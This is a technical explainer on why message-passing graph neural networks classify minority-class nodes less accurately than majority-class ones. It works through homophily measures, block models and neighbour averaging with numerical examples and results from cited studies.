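# Majority-class bias in message-passing graph neural networks and the role of homophily

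## What are message passing, homophily and class imbalance?

Majority-class bias in graph neural networks is a tendency to classify the nodes of a large class more accurately than the nodes of small classes. A graph is a set of items (nodes) and the links between them (edges). A graph neural network predicts something about each node from the node's own data and the data of the nodes around it. Most do this by message passing. They start with a vector of numbers for each node and update it, step by step, by combining it with the vectors of the node's neighbours. The final vector is the node's representation, which the network uses to predict the node's class.

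Suppose a library holds 1,000 papers, 900 on one topic and 100 on another, with citations as the edges of a graph. A librarian labels a few dozen papers by hand and trains a network to sort the rest. Most papers cite their own topic, so a paper on the large topic tends to have many neighbours like itself, and combining its vector with theirs makes its topic easier to identify. A paper on the small topic has fewer of its own kind to cite. If two of its three references are to papers on the large topic, its combined vector can resemble that of a large-topic paper, and the network then puts it in the wrong class. This is the usual explanation, but the error could also come from which papers the librarian labelled, or from where training placed the decision boundary, the surface in representation space where the predicted class changes.

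### Node classification and the GCN layer

Sorting the library is an example of node classification, which means predicting the class of each node when only some nodes have labels. In the usual setup, the network has the whole graph and every node's features during training, but few labels. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) used 20 labelled papers per class. That gives 140 labels on Cora, a citation graph of 2,708 papers in seven classes, and 60 on PubMed, which has 19,717 papers in three classes, so only 0.3% of PubMed's nodes are labelled.

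The network they introduced, the graph convolutional network or GCN, is the standard simple case of message passing. One layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right),$$

where row $v$ of $H^{(l)}$ is the vector for node $v$ at layer $l$ (at the start, its raw features). $\tilde{A}$ is the table of edges with a link from every node to itself added, $\tilde{D}$ holds the row sums of $\tilde{A}$, $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of learned weights and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. For a single node $v$ with degree $d_v$ (its number of neighbours), the formula becomes

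$$\mathbf{h}_v' = \sigma\left(\sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{\mathbf{h}_u W}{\sqrt{(d_v+1)(d_u+1)}}\right),$$

with $\mathcal{N}(v)$ the set of neighbours of $v$.

Suppose each paper in the library has two features: the share of its technical terms that come from the large topic's vocabulary, and the share that come from the small topic's. A small-topic paper $v$ has features (0.2, 0.8). Two of its three neighbours are large-topic papers with features (1, 0), and the third is a small-topic paper with features (0.2, 0.8).

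1. It averages. If all four papers have degree 3, every weight is $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 4} = 0.25$, and the weighted sum is (0.6, 0.4). The features of $v$ leaned clearly toward the small topic; the average leans toward the large one.
2. It multiplies by the learned matrix. Say training has produced a $W$ with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Then (0.6, 0.4) becomes (0.8, 0.2). The same $W$ applies to every node in the graph.
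3. It applies the nonlinearity. Kipf and Welling use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero and here changes nothing.
4. If this is where the network stops, the softmax function, $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, turns the two scores into probabilities: 0.65 for the large topic and 0.35 for the small one.

With the same weights but no averaging, $v$ would have received a probability of 0.80 for the small topic. This toy example uses numbers chosen to produce the error. The word "average" is slightly loose, because a GCN gives less weight to neighbours with many links. If one of the neighbours had degree 99 instead of 3, its weight would fall from 0.25 to $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 100} = 0.05$. Theoretical work often uses a plain mean over the node and its neighbours instead.

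Kipf and Welling's network has two such layers, with softmax in place of ReLU after the second, so each prediction draws on nodes up to two links away. Training adjusts the matrices to reduce the prediction error on the labelled nodes only, but unlabelled nodes still affect the predictions because their features enter their neighbours' averages. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (Luan, Hua and colleagues, 2024) points out that without the averaging step, a GCN is exactly a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary network that uses a node's features and ignores the graph. The MLP is therefore the natural baseline for measuring what the graph contributes.

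### Three measures of homophily

Whether averaging helps a node depends heavily on who its neighbours are. Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to share a class, and heterophily the tendency of linked nodes to differ in class. For one node the natural measure is local homophily, the share of its neighbours that belong to its own class:

$$h_v = \frac{s_v}{d_v},$$

where $s_v$ counts the neighbours of $v$ that share its class and $d_v$ is its degree. The paper in the example has $h_v = 1/3$. For a whole graph the most common measure is edge homophily, the share of edges whose two ends belong to one class:

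$$h_{edge} = \frac{m_{same}}{|E|},$$

with $m_{same}$ the number of such edges and $|E|$ the number of all edges.

Edge homophily rises when one class is large, even if the edges have nothing to do with class. Suppose the 1,000 papers cited each other at random. Each end of a citation would land on the large topic with probability 0.9 and on the small one with probability 0.1, so a share of $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ of the citations would stay within a topic. Judged by that number alone, the graph would look strongly homophilic. *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) compares two random graphs of 100 nodes. The expected edge homophily is 0.5 when the classes have 50 nodes each and 0.9608 when they have 98 and 2.

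Platonov, Babenko and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification*, recommend adjusted homophily instead, which subtracts what chance alone would produce:

$$h_{adj} = \frac{h_{edge} - \sum_k D_k^2/(2|E|)^2}{1 - \sum_k D_k^2/(2|E|)^2}.$$

$D_k$ is the sum of the degrees of all nodes in class $k$. A graph has $2|E|$ edge ends, and $D_k$ of them belong to class $k$, so $(D_k/2|E|)^2$ is the chance that two ends picked at random both belong to class $k$. The denominator rescales the result so that a graph with only same-class edges scores 1. For the randomly citing library, with equal average degrees in both topics, the measure is $(0.82 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) = 0$. If 91% of citations stayed within a topic, it would be $0.09/0.18 = 0.5$. The measure has an expected value of 0 on both of Mironov and Prokhorenkova's random graphs.

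The correction can be large on real data. Platonov and colleagues report that a two-class graph called questions has an edge homophily of 0.84 but an adjusted homophily of 0.02, so chance accounts for nearly all of the 0.84.

Adjusted homophily also has flaws. Its minimum varies from graph to graph, and when its value is low, adding an edge between two different classes can raise it. Mironov and Prokhorenkova designed another measure, unbiased homophily, to fix this. The second flaw matters little here, because Platonov and colleagues proved that above 0.5, adding an edge always moves adjusted homophily in the right direction, and the four main graphs described below all score above 0.5. A more serious limit is that any single figure for a graph averages over very different neighbourhoods. In *Understanding When Graph Convolutional Networks Help*, Subedi, Kerstetter and colleagues (2025)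 found that 77.7% of edges in a graph of Amazon products join products of the same category, but in one of the ten categories, only 51.1% of a product's neighbours share its category.

### Two kinds of imbalance, two kinds of majority

The majority class is the one with many nodes, a minority class one with few, and the imbalance ratio $\rho$ is the size of the first divided by that of the second. In the library $\rho = 9$. (Some papers divide the other way round and print a number below 1.)

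Class-size imbalance is a difference in how many nodes of each class the graph contains, and label imbalance is a difference in how many labelled nodes of each class the network trains on. Either can occur without the other. Kipf and Welling use 20 labels per class, whatever the class sizes. Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2021), in *Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification*, analysed a theoretical model in which the two classes have equal expected sizes but the labelled fraction of each can differ. Subedi and colleagues split their Amazon graph so that the training set kept the graph's class proportions, which produces both imbalances, and then gave errors on small classes more weight during training to compensate. Such an experiment cannot easily show which imbalance caused an error, because both disadvantage the same classes.

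"Majority" can refer to class size or to neighbourhood type in this literature. *Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses "majority nodes" for nodes with the prevailing kind of neighbourhood, regardless of class size. For example, in a graph where most nodes have $h_v > 0.5$, those nodes are the majority nodes. To avoid confusion, it is clearer to call the level of local homophily that most nodes in a graph have the common pattern, and a level that few have a rare pattern. In a homophilic graph, a small-topic paper that cites only small-topic papers belongs to the minority class but has the common pattern, while a large-topic paper that mostly cites the other topic belongs to the majority class but has a rare pattern.

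The two groupings probably overlap in many graphs, since nodes of small classes have fewer potential neighbours of their own class, but findings about one may not apply to the other. Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) argue in *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity* that earlier studies had not separated the effects of low homophily, rare neighbourhood patterns and class composition on how hard a group of nodes is to classify.

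### Scores that count every class equally

Accuracy, the share of nodes classified correctly, is a poor instrument for detecting any of this, because the majority class supplies most of the nodes. Consider three ways of sorting the 900 large-topic and 100 small-topic papers:

| Correct on large topic | Correct on small topic | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
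| 880 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 810 of 900 | 90 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The classifier in the first row assigns every paper to the large topic and still reaches 90% accuracy. The classifier in the second row has higher accuracy than the one in the third, although it misses more than half of the papers in the small topic.

Balanced accuracy is the share of each class's nodes that the network classifies correctly, averaged over the classes. Macro-F1 averages the per-class score $F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)$, where $TP$ is the number of nodes in the class that the network found, $FN$ the number it missed and $FP$ the number of nodes from other classes that it wrongly assigned there. Both give each class equal weight regardless of size, but they can disagree. In the third row, the network wrongly assigns 90 large-topic papers to the small topic, as many as it correctly places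 there. In balanced accuracy, these mistakes count only as a 10% error rate on the large topic, but in macro-F1 they also lower the small topic's score, to 0.64.

When researchers score a subset of nodes, such as all nodes with low local homophily, the subset may contain no nodes of some class. Ness and colleagues compute macro-F1 over only the classes present, and they note that the average may then cover different classes for different subsets. A gap in macro-F1 between two subsets can therefore come partly from which classes they contain.

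### Block models

Class sizes, degrees and homophily all vary together in real graphs, so theorists use random graphs in which they can set each one separately. The stochastic block model assigns every node to a class, then independently draws an edge between each pair of nodes with a probability that depends only on their classes. The simplest version has two probabilities, $p$ for a pair in the same class and $q$ for a pair in different classes. If $p > q$, the graph is homophilic. With two equal classes, a node's expected local homophily is roughly $p/(p+q)$, so $p = 0.03$ and $q = 0.01$ give 0.75. *Community Detection and Stochastic Block Models* (2017) gives a general definition that also allows unequal classes, in which case large and small classes have different local homophily even with the same $p$ and $q$.

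The contextual stochastic block model adds node features to the stochastic block model. *Contextual Stochastic Block Models* (Deshpande, Montanari and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to study how much a graph and its node features jointly reveal about hidden groups. In Baranwal and colleagues' version, each node draws a feature vector from a Gaussian distribution around its class mean, $\mu$ or $\nu$. The distance between $\mu$ and $\nu$ controls how informative the features are, and the gap between $p$ and $q$ controls how informative the edges are. Both papers assume two classes of about equal size. *Optimal Inference in Contextual Stochastic Block Models* (2023) keeps that assumption in its main text, to match earlier work on graph neural networks, and covers unequal groups in an appendix. Results from the equal-sized model are relevant to homophily and degree, but they need an extra step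 before they apply to class size.

### Four graphs

Most of the relevant experiments on real data use one or more of the following graphs. The figures come from Platonov and colleagues, who removed duplicate edges and links from a node to itself before computing them.

| Graph | Nodes, edges and classes | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Edge homophily | Adjusted homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
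| Cora | papers, citations, topics | 2,708 | 5,278 | 7 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| PubMed | papers, citations, type of diabetes | 19,717 | 44,324 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| ogbn-arxiv | papers, citations, subject areas | 169,343 | 1,157,799 | 40 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Amazon Computers | products, frequent joint purchases, categories | 13,752 | 245,861 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

Subedi and colleagues used the Amazon Computers graph. They report 491,722 edges, twice the figure above, because they count each edge once in each direction. The graph's largest category holds 37.5% of the products and its smallest 2.1%, an imbalance ratio of about 18. All four graphs are homophilic, but homophily depends on the labels as much as on the edges. For example, the arxiv-year dataset is the ogbn-arxiv graph with different labels, and its adjusted homophily is 0.01.

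## Why do majority-class nodes have more neighbours of their own class?

A majority-class node has more neighbours of its own class mainly because there are more such nodes for it to link to. The stochastic block model makes this exact. Take a graph with $n_1$ minority nodes and $\rho n_1$ majority nodes, and link probabilities $p$ within a class and $q$ between classes. A minority node has about $n_1$ possible partners in its own class and $\rho n_1$ in the other class, and for a majority node the numbers swap. The expected degrees are therefore

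$$d_{min} = n_1(p + \rho q), \qquad d_{maj} = n_1(\rho p + q),$$

and dividing each node's own-class neighbours by its degree gives the local homophily of the two classes:

$$h_{min} = \frac{p}{p + \rho q}, \qquad h_{maj} = \frac{\rho p}{\rho p + q}.$$

These formulas ignore that a node cannot link to itself. With $\rho = 1$ both reduce to $p/(p+q)$, the value for two equal classes. As $\rho$ grows, $h_{min}$ falls toward 0 and $h_{maj}$ rises toward 1, even though $p$ and $q$ stay fixed and are the same for both classes. If a graph has more than two classes, all with the same $p$ and $q$, the minority formula holds for every class when $\rho$ is replaced by the ratio of nodes outside the class to nodes inside it.

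### A worked graph

Suppose a graph has 100 minority nodes and 1,000 majority nodes, with $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.002$, so that $\rho = 10$.

| Expected value | Minority node | Majority node |
|---|---|---|
| Own-class neighbours | 100 × 0.01 = 1 | 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 |
| Other-class neighbours | 1,000 × 0.002 = 2 | 100 × 0.002 = 0.2 |
| Degree | 3 | 10.2 |
| Local homophily | 0.33 | 0.98 |

Two nodes of the same class are five times as likely to link as two nodes of different classes, so the graph is homophilic. A minority node still has twice as many neighbours from other classes as from its own, because the other classes contain ten times as many nodes.

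The majority node also has 3.4 times as many neighbours as the minority node. *GraphSB* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on imbalanced graphs, calls this ratio the degree disparity and writes it as $(q + \rho p)/(p + \rho q)$. Its example uses $p = 0.5$, $q = 0.1$ and $\rho = 10$. That graph is fifty times denser than the worked graph but has the same two local homophilies, 0.333 and 0.980, because they depend only on $p/q$ and the imbalance ratio $\rho$.

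When the expected values are this small, individual nodes vary a lot around them. About 37% of minority nodes have no neighbour of their own class, including about 5% that have no neighbours at all, while about 18% have more neighbours from their own class than from the other. Fewer than one in 20,000 majority nodes would have no neighbour of their own class.

Homophily scores for the whole graph do not show what share of minority nodes' neighbours are in their own class. The worked graph has an edge homophily of 0.96, because only about 200 of its 5,245 expected edges join the two classes, but its adjusted homophily is 0.31. With the same $p$ and $q$ but equal class sizes, the scores would be 0.83 and 0.67, so the class imbalance alone raises edge homophily and lowers adjusted homophily. Karimi and Oliveira (2022), in *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in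 networks*, found the same problem with nominal assortativity, a network science score whose formula matches adjusted homophily on undirected graphs. They showed that it takes different values on networks with identical group mixing when the group sizes differ. It can also be zero for a network in which one group is homophilic and the other heterophilic.

### The ambivalent message-passing theorem

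Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Class-Imbalanced Graph Learning without Class Rebalancing*, turned this asymmetry into a theorem. They use "ambivalent message passing" for the situation of a node that receives many messages from other classes, and measure it by a coefficient $\alpha$, the expected number of foreign nodes divided by the expected number of own-class nodes in the neighbourhood. For direct neighbours in the block model,

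$$\frac{\alpha_{min}}{\alpha_{maj}} = \frac{\rho q/p}{q/(\rho p)} = \rho^2.$$

On the worked graph, $\alpha$ is 2/1 = 2 for the minority and 0.2/10 = 0.02 for the majority. The ratio is 100, or $10^2$, as the theorem requires. On the citation graph PubMed, the measured values are 1.357 for a minority class and 0.179 for a majority class.

The theorem also covers larger neighbourhoods. Within $k$ hops, for a large graph, the ratio approaches

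$$\rho^2\left(\frac{1 + \rho\beta + \dots + (\rho\beta)^{k-1}}{1 + \beta + \dots + \beta^{k-1}}\right)^2,$$

where $\beta = n_1 p$ is the expected number of own-class neighbours of a minority node. On the worked graph $\beta = 1$, so two hops give $(10 \cdot 11/2)^2 = 3{,}025$. This growth comes from the majority nodes' higher degree: a foreign neighbour of a minority node brings in ten further majority nodes, while its one own-class neighbour brings in only one further minority node.

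The figure of 3,025 depends on how Liu and colleagues count. They include a distant node only if all the nodes on the path after the starting node share one class. This excludes, for example, the minority nodes that a majority node reaches through its majority neighbours. There are about 10 × 0.2 = 2 of these, five times the theorem's total of 0.4 minority nodes within two hops of a majority node.

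Counting every path changes the result considerably:

- A minority node has about 2.4 own-class and 24 foreign nodes within two hops, so $\alpha = 10$.
- A majority node has about 110.4 own-class and 2.4 foreign nodes, so $\alpha \approx 0.022$.

The ratio is then 460. It still grows with the number of hops, but much more slowly, and nearly all of the growth comes from the minority's $\alpha$, which rises from 2 to 10 while the majority's barely changes. The formula also holds only in the limit of large graphs. At three hops it would give a majority node 1,110 own-class nodes, more than the example graph contains.

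### What stronger homophily changes

The one-hop ratio of $\rho^2$ does not depend on $p$ or $q$, so it is a poor guide to how bad the minority's position is. If $p/q$ were 1,000 instead of 5 at $\rho = 10$, the minority's $\alpha$ would still be 100 times the majority's, but the values would be 0.01 and 0.0001, and almost all neighbours in both classes would share the node's class. Local homophily does change with $p/q$. The table shows this at $\rho = 10$, with the minority's value at $\rho = 100$ in the last column.

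| $p/q$ | $h_{min}$ | $h_{maj}$ | Difference | Majority degree ÷ minority degree | $h_{min}$ if $\rho = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1.75 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 3.40 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 5.05 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 9.10 | 0.50 |

Stronger homophily narrows the gap in $h$ between the classes, because the minority's $h$ rises toward 1 while the majority's is already close to 1. The gap is widest at $p = q$, where it equals $(\rho-1)/(\rho+1)$, but there edges are independent of class and all nodes have the same mix of neighbours (91% majority nodes when $\rho = 10$).

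When $p/q$ is between 1 and $\rho$, edges carry information about class and the graph as a whole looks homophilic, but most of the average minority node's neighbours belong to a different class. This range is wide when $\rho$ is large. At $\rho = 100$, two nodes of the same class must be more than 100 times as likely to link as two nodes of different classes before a minority node can expect most of its neighbours to share its class. The graph-level homophily score is therefore most misleading for minority nodes when homophily is moderate and the imbalance ratio is large.

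Stronger homophily makes minority neighbourhoods purer, but it also widens the gap in the degree column. The ratio of majority to minority degree approaches $\rho$ as $p/q$ grows. At $p/q = 100$, a minority node has almost only own-class neighbours, but a majority node has about nine times as many neighbours in total.

### Do all classes have the same p?

All of this assumes that pairs of minority nodes and pairs of majority nodes link with the same probability $p$, but only one of the theorem's two factors of $\rho$ depends on that assumption. That factor comes from the number of own-class neighbours, which in the worked graph is 10 for majority nodes and 1 for minority nodes. The other factor appears in any two-class graph, however its edges were formed. Every edge between the classes has one end in each, so the minority's average number of neighbours from the other class is exactly $\rho$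 times the majority's. In the worked graph these averages are 2 and 0.2.

If the 100 minority nodes were linked to each other with probability 0.1 instead of 0.01, each would have 10 neighbours in its own class and 2 from outside it. Its local homophily would be 0.83 and its degree would be 12, higher than the majority's 10.2. A small class can be this densely linked. For example, papers in a small research field may cite each other very often.

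The best set of measurements by class that bears on this comes from graph anomaly detection, where the minority class consists of fraudulent or otherwise abnormal nodes. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Homophily Disparity in Graph Anomaly Detection*, computed the average local homophily of each class in ten graphs:

| Graph | What links two nodes | Minority share of nodes | Minority $h$ | Majority $h$ |
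|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | same hashtag | 10.3% | 0.858 | 0.977 |
| T-Finance | transactions | 4.6% | 0.543 | 0.976 |
| Tolokers | joint work | 21.8% | 0.476 | 0.679 |
| Elliptic | payments | 9.8% | 0.234 | 0.985 |
| YelpChi | reviewer interaction | 14.5% | 0.195 | 0.867 |
| T-Social | friendship | 3.0% | 0.174 | 0.900 |
| Questions | answers to questions | 3.0% | 0.111 | 0.922 |
| Amazon | related reviews | 9.5% | 0.102 | 0.968 |
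| DGraph-Fin | loan guarantees | 1.3% | 0.013 | 0.997 |
| Reddit | same post | 3.3% | 0.000 | 0.994 |

The minority class has lower homophily than the majority class in all ten graphs, often much lower. But class sizes do not determine how large the gap is. Weibo and Amazon (a graph of reviewers, not the product graph Amazon Computers) both have a minority share of about 10%, yet their minority homophilies are 0.858 and 0.102.

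These figures also allow a rough test of the assumption that both classes share a single $p$. If they do, the majority's local homophily and the class sizes determine $p/q$, and therefore the minority's local homophily. On YelpChi the predicted value is 0.16, close to the measured 0.195. On Weibo it is 0.36 against a measured 0.858, and on T-Finance 0.09 against 0.543, so minority nodes in those graphs connect to each other far more than the model predicts. On Reddit the model overestimates, predicting 0.16 when the measured value is zero. Assuming a single $p$ therefore seems reasonable for predicting the direction of the gap, but not its size.

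Some of the gap in these graphs may be specific to fraud. Fraudsters have a reason to link to ordinary accounts, because it hides them, but researchers writing on a small topic have no such reason to cite papers outside it. *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (2026), a pre-registered audit of anomaly detection methods, tested a similar idea. One of its registered predictions was that real fraud classes would be more scattered than ordinary classes relabelled as anomalies, but the data contradicted it. The median same-class share of neighbours was 0.08 for the fraud class in Amazon and 0.16 in Yelp, but 0.63 in T-Finance. In ogbn-mag, a graph of 736,389 papers with the publication venue as the class, the audit covered 15 small venues of 129 to 199 papers each. In 11 of them, the median paper had no neighbour from its own venue. These classes are scattered without any concealment, since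 they are tiny and venue presumably has only a weak influence on citations.

Ordinary multi-class benchmark graphs show the same tendency, with exceptions. *Heterophily-Based Graph Neural Network for Imbalanced Classification* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2024) averages local homophily by class on Cora and finds it lower in the smaller classes. The paper also reports that Cora and Coauthor CS, a co-authorship graph of computer scientists, have almost the same edge homophily (0.81) but imbalance ratios of 4.5 and 35, so here too a single score does not show the minority's position.

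Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Tackling the Imbalance for GNNs*, used a slightly different measure on five benchmark graphs. Their label difference index is the distance between the class shares among a node's neighbours and the shares it would have if all neighbours belonged to its own class, scaled from 0 to 1. With two classes it equals $1 - h_v$. With more classes, it is larger when the neighbours from other classes all share one class than when they are spread over several. Smaller classes generally had higher values, but ranking the classes by this index did not exactly reverse their ranking by size. In the citation graph CiteSeer, nodes from the large class they examined mostly had low values, while those from the small class were spread more evenly over the whole range, so many nodes go against the trend for their class. In Amazon Computers, Subedi and colleagues found local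 homophily from 50.9% to 91.5% across the ten categories.

### Do small classes have fewer neighbours?

There is less evidence on degree than on homophily, and the block model is less reliable for degree. In the model, a node's number of links grows with the number of nodes it could link to. But a paper's reference list is not shorter just because its topic is small. The paper may cite more papers from other topics instead.

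*Visibility of minorities in social networks* (Karimi, Génois and colleagues, 2017) studies a model closer to that situation. The network grows one node at a time, and each new node makes a fixed number of links. It links to an existing node with probability proportional to that node's current degree, multiplied by $\eta$ if the two nodes share a group and by $1 - \eta$ if they do not. At $\eta = 0.5$ there is no group preference, so $\eta/(1-\eta)$ corresponds roughly to $p/q$.

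With a minority of 20%, the results depend on $\eta$ in a way the block model does not reproduce:

- At $\eta = 0$, when nodes link only to the other group, the minority receives more than 40% of all link ends.
- At $\eta = 0.5$ it receives 20%, its share of the nodes.
- Between 0.5 and 1 it receives less than 20%, with the largest disadvantage in the growth of degree around 0.8.
- At $\eta = 1$ the groups are completely separate, and the minority is back at 20%.

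The recovery at the end happens because each new node adds the same number of links, whichever group it joins. The block model has no such recovery, and its degree ratio climbs to $\rho$.

However, the gap in local homophily persists in the growing network. At $\eta = 0.8$, the minority holds less than 20% of the link ends, so a new minority node links to its own group less than half the time. A new majority node links to its own group more than 90% of the time.

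Karimi and colleagues also estimated the preferences in three real networks. One of them linked 280,200 computer scientists by joint papers. Women made up 23% of this network, and the preferences were almost equal, 0.56 for women and 0.57 for men. With $p/q \approx 1.3$ and $\rho \approx 3.4$, the block-model formulas would give women a local homophily of about 0.28 and men about 0.82. So two groups with nearly the same, rather weak preference for their own members can have very different neighbourhoods.

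In a small network of physics citations, the minority topic had 38% of the papers and a preference of 0.8, compared with 1 for the larger topic. Its papers were strongly underrepresented among those with the highest degree. The third network links buyers and sellers of sex and is completely heterophilic, with no links within either group. Buyers are the minority at 40%, but they have the higher average degree, 5.9 compared with 3.9 for sellers, because both groups share the same 39,044 links.

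Homophily can lower a minority's degree even without preferential attachment, the tendency of new nodes to link to nodes that already have many links. In *Stronger together?*, Oliveira, Neuhäuser and Karimi (2024) used a model without preferential attachment in which the two groups can differ in how strongly they prefer their own members. A group that prefers its own members more strongly prefers the other group less, so it gains links inside the group but loses links outside it. They proved that in a large network, strengthening the minority's preference for its own members lowers its average degree relative to the majority's whenever the minority makes up less than 25% of the nodes, or $\rho > 3$. The majority's preference for its own members does not affect this threshold.

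With the worked graph's class sizes, raising the minority's preference by 0.01 gives each minority node about 1 more own-class neighbour and removes 5 foreign ones, so its neighbourhood becomes smaller and purer. Each majority node loses only 0.5 foreign neighbours. In the plain block model, the same increase in the minority's $p$ would add the one neighbour and remove none, because $q$ would not change. Which model describes a graph better depends on whether its links compete with each other, and that probably differs from graph to graph.

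Few studies measure degree by class directly. *DGraph* (2022), which introduced the loan graph in the table above, found that, on average, fraudsters and normal users had similar numbers of incoming links, but fraudsters had 0.75 outgoing links and normal users had 1.73.

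## What does averaging over neighbours do to each class's representations?

Averaging over neighbours moves each class's mean representation toward the other class's and reduces the random noise around that mean. For minority nodes, the shift is usually larger and the noise reduction smaller, because they have a larger share of neighbours from the other class and fewer neighbours in total.

### One averaging step

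The contextual block model lets us calculate both effects exactly. Suppose each node has a single numerical feature, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean −1 for minority nodes, mean +1 for majority nodes and variance 1 for both. One step replaces each node's feature with the unweighted mean of its neighbours' features. We can leave out the learned matrix $W$, as *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (Ma, Shah and colleagues, 2021) does, because a linear classifier after the averaging step can absorb it.

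A node with local homophily $h$ receives a share $h$ of its messages from its own class and $1-h$ from the other. Its expected value after the step is

$$h\mu_{own} + (1-h)\mu_{other} = \mu_{own} + (1-h)(\mu_{other} - \mu_{own}),$$

so the class mean travels toward the other class by its share of foreign neighbours. The noise in the $d$ messages is independent from node to node, so its variance falls from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2/d$.

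In the worked graph, a minority node has 3 neighbours and $h = 0.33$, and a majority node has 10.2 neighbours and $h = 0.98$.

| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Mean before averaging | −1 | +1 |
| Mean after averaging | +0.33 | +0.96 |
| Standard deviation before | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation after | 0.58 | 0.31 |

The minority's mean crosses zero and ends up on the majority's side, while the majority's mean barely moves.

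Together the two effects make up the representation error. Measured as the mean squared distance from the point where the node's class started, it is

$$(1-h)^2(\mu_{other}-\mu_{own})^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{d}.$$

Before averaging, the error is 1 for both classes. Afterwards it is 1.78 + 0.33 = 2.11 for the minority and 0.002 + 0.098 = 0.10 for the majority, so one step roughly doubles the minority's error and cuts the majority's to about a tenth. Adding edges reduces only the second term in each sum, so with five times as many edges and the same $p/q$, the minority's error is still 1.84.

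Averaging reduces noise even when the features are not Gaussian. For any bounded features, Ma and colleagues proved an upper bound on the probability that a node's representation is farther than a distance $t$ from its expected position, and this bound falls exponentially with $t^2$ times the node's degree.

### How many nodes end up on the wrong side?

Representation error does not translate directly into misclassified nodes, because the decision boundary can move too. Suppose the boundary minimises the sum of the two classes' error rates, weighting the classes equally. A boundary weighted by class frequency would sit closer to the minority class. Before averaging, the equally weighted boundary lies at 0 and each class has an error rate of 16%, the chance that a Gaussian variable falls more than one standard deviation below its mean.

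After averaging, the best boundary lies where the two bell curves cross, at 0.59. The minority's error is then the chance that a Gaussian with mean 0.33 and standard deviation 0.58 exceeds 0.59, which is 33%. The majority's error is 12%. (The curves cross again at 1.86, but this changes both figures by less than half a percentage point.)

If averaging had moved the means but left the noise unchanged, both classes would have an error of 38%. The gap between their error rates therefore comes from the noise, because averaging divides the majority's variance by 10.2 and the minority's by only 3. The shift in the means hurts both classes by bringing the means closer together. But if the boundary had stayed at 0, where it was before averaging, 72% of minority nodes would be on the wrong side, compared with 0.1% of majority nodes.

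Adding edges while keeping $p/q$ fixed leaves the means where they are and reduces the noise:

| | Minority degree | Majority degree | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | | | 16% | 16% |
| Worked graph | 3 | 10.2 | 33% | 12% |
| Twice the edges | 6 | 20.4 | 21% | 9% |
| Five times the edges | 15 | 51 | 7% | 3% |
| Ten times the edges | 30 | 102 | 2% | 1% |

Averaging hurts the minority class when the graph has fewer than about 2.8 times the edges of the worked graph, the density at which a minority node has 8.3 neighbours. Above that density it helps, even though two thirds of a minority node's neighbours belong to another class in every row of the table. The majority class benefits in every row.

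These figures assume that every node has exactly the expected mix of neighbours and that no node includes itself in its average. The next table relaxes both assumptions for the worked graph. When the mix varies, each of a minority node's 3 neighbours belongs to the minority with probability 1/3, independently of the others, and the boundary stays where it was for the fixed mix. Each cell gives the minority's error first and the majority's second.

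| What a node averages | Fixed mix | Varying mix |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours only, plain mean | 33%, 12% | 38%, 13% |
| Neighbours and itself, plain mean | 15%, 7% | 21%, 8% |
| Neighbours and itself, GCN weights | 6%, 4% | 11%, 6% |

Relaxing the two simplifications has opposite effects on the minority. Letting the mix of neighbours vary hurts it, because some minority nodes then have three neighbours from the other class. Including a node's own feature helps a lot, because with only three neighbours it makes up a quarter of the average. GCN weights help further by giving less weight to neighbours with many links, which here are mostly majority nodes, although the size of the benefit depends on where zero lies on the feature scale.

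The 33% applies to plain neighbour averaging, and a GCN layer on the same graph would lower the minority's error. Whether plain averaging helps or hurts the minority depends on density. The more of its own features a node keeps, the less density the minority needs to benefit. The majority still does better than the minority in every row.

### How fast do the class means converge?

Let $m$ and $M$ be the minority and majority means before a step, and $m'$ and $M'$ the means after it. Then

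$$m' = h_{min}\,m + (1-h_{min})M, \qquad M' = (1-h_{maj})m + h_{maj}M,$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$m' - M' = (h_{min} + h_{maj} - 1)(m - M).$$

Each step multiplies the distance between the class means by the same factor, $\lambda = h_{min} + h_{maj} - 1$. On the worked graph $\lambda = 0.33 + 0.98 - 1 = 0.31$, so the distance falls from 2 to 0.63. In terms of the block model,

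$$\lambda = \frac{\rho(p^2 - q^2)}{(p+\rho q)(\rho p+q)}.$$

When the classes are the same size, this reduces to $(p-q)/(p+q)$, which is 0.67 for the same $p/q = 5$. Class imbalance alone therefore halves the distance that remains after a step. If $p = q$, the factor is 0 and one step erases the difference between the classes. If all edges join different classes, the factor is −1, so the classes swap places and remain perfectly separable.

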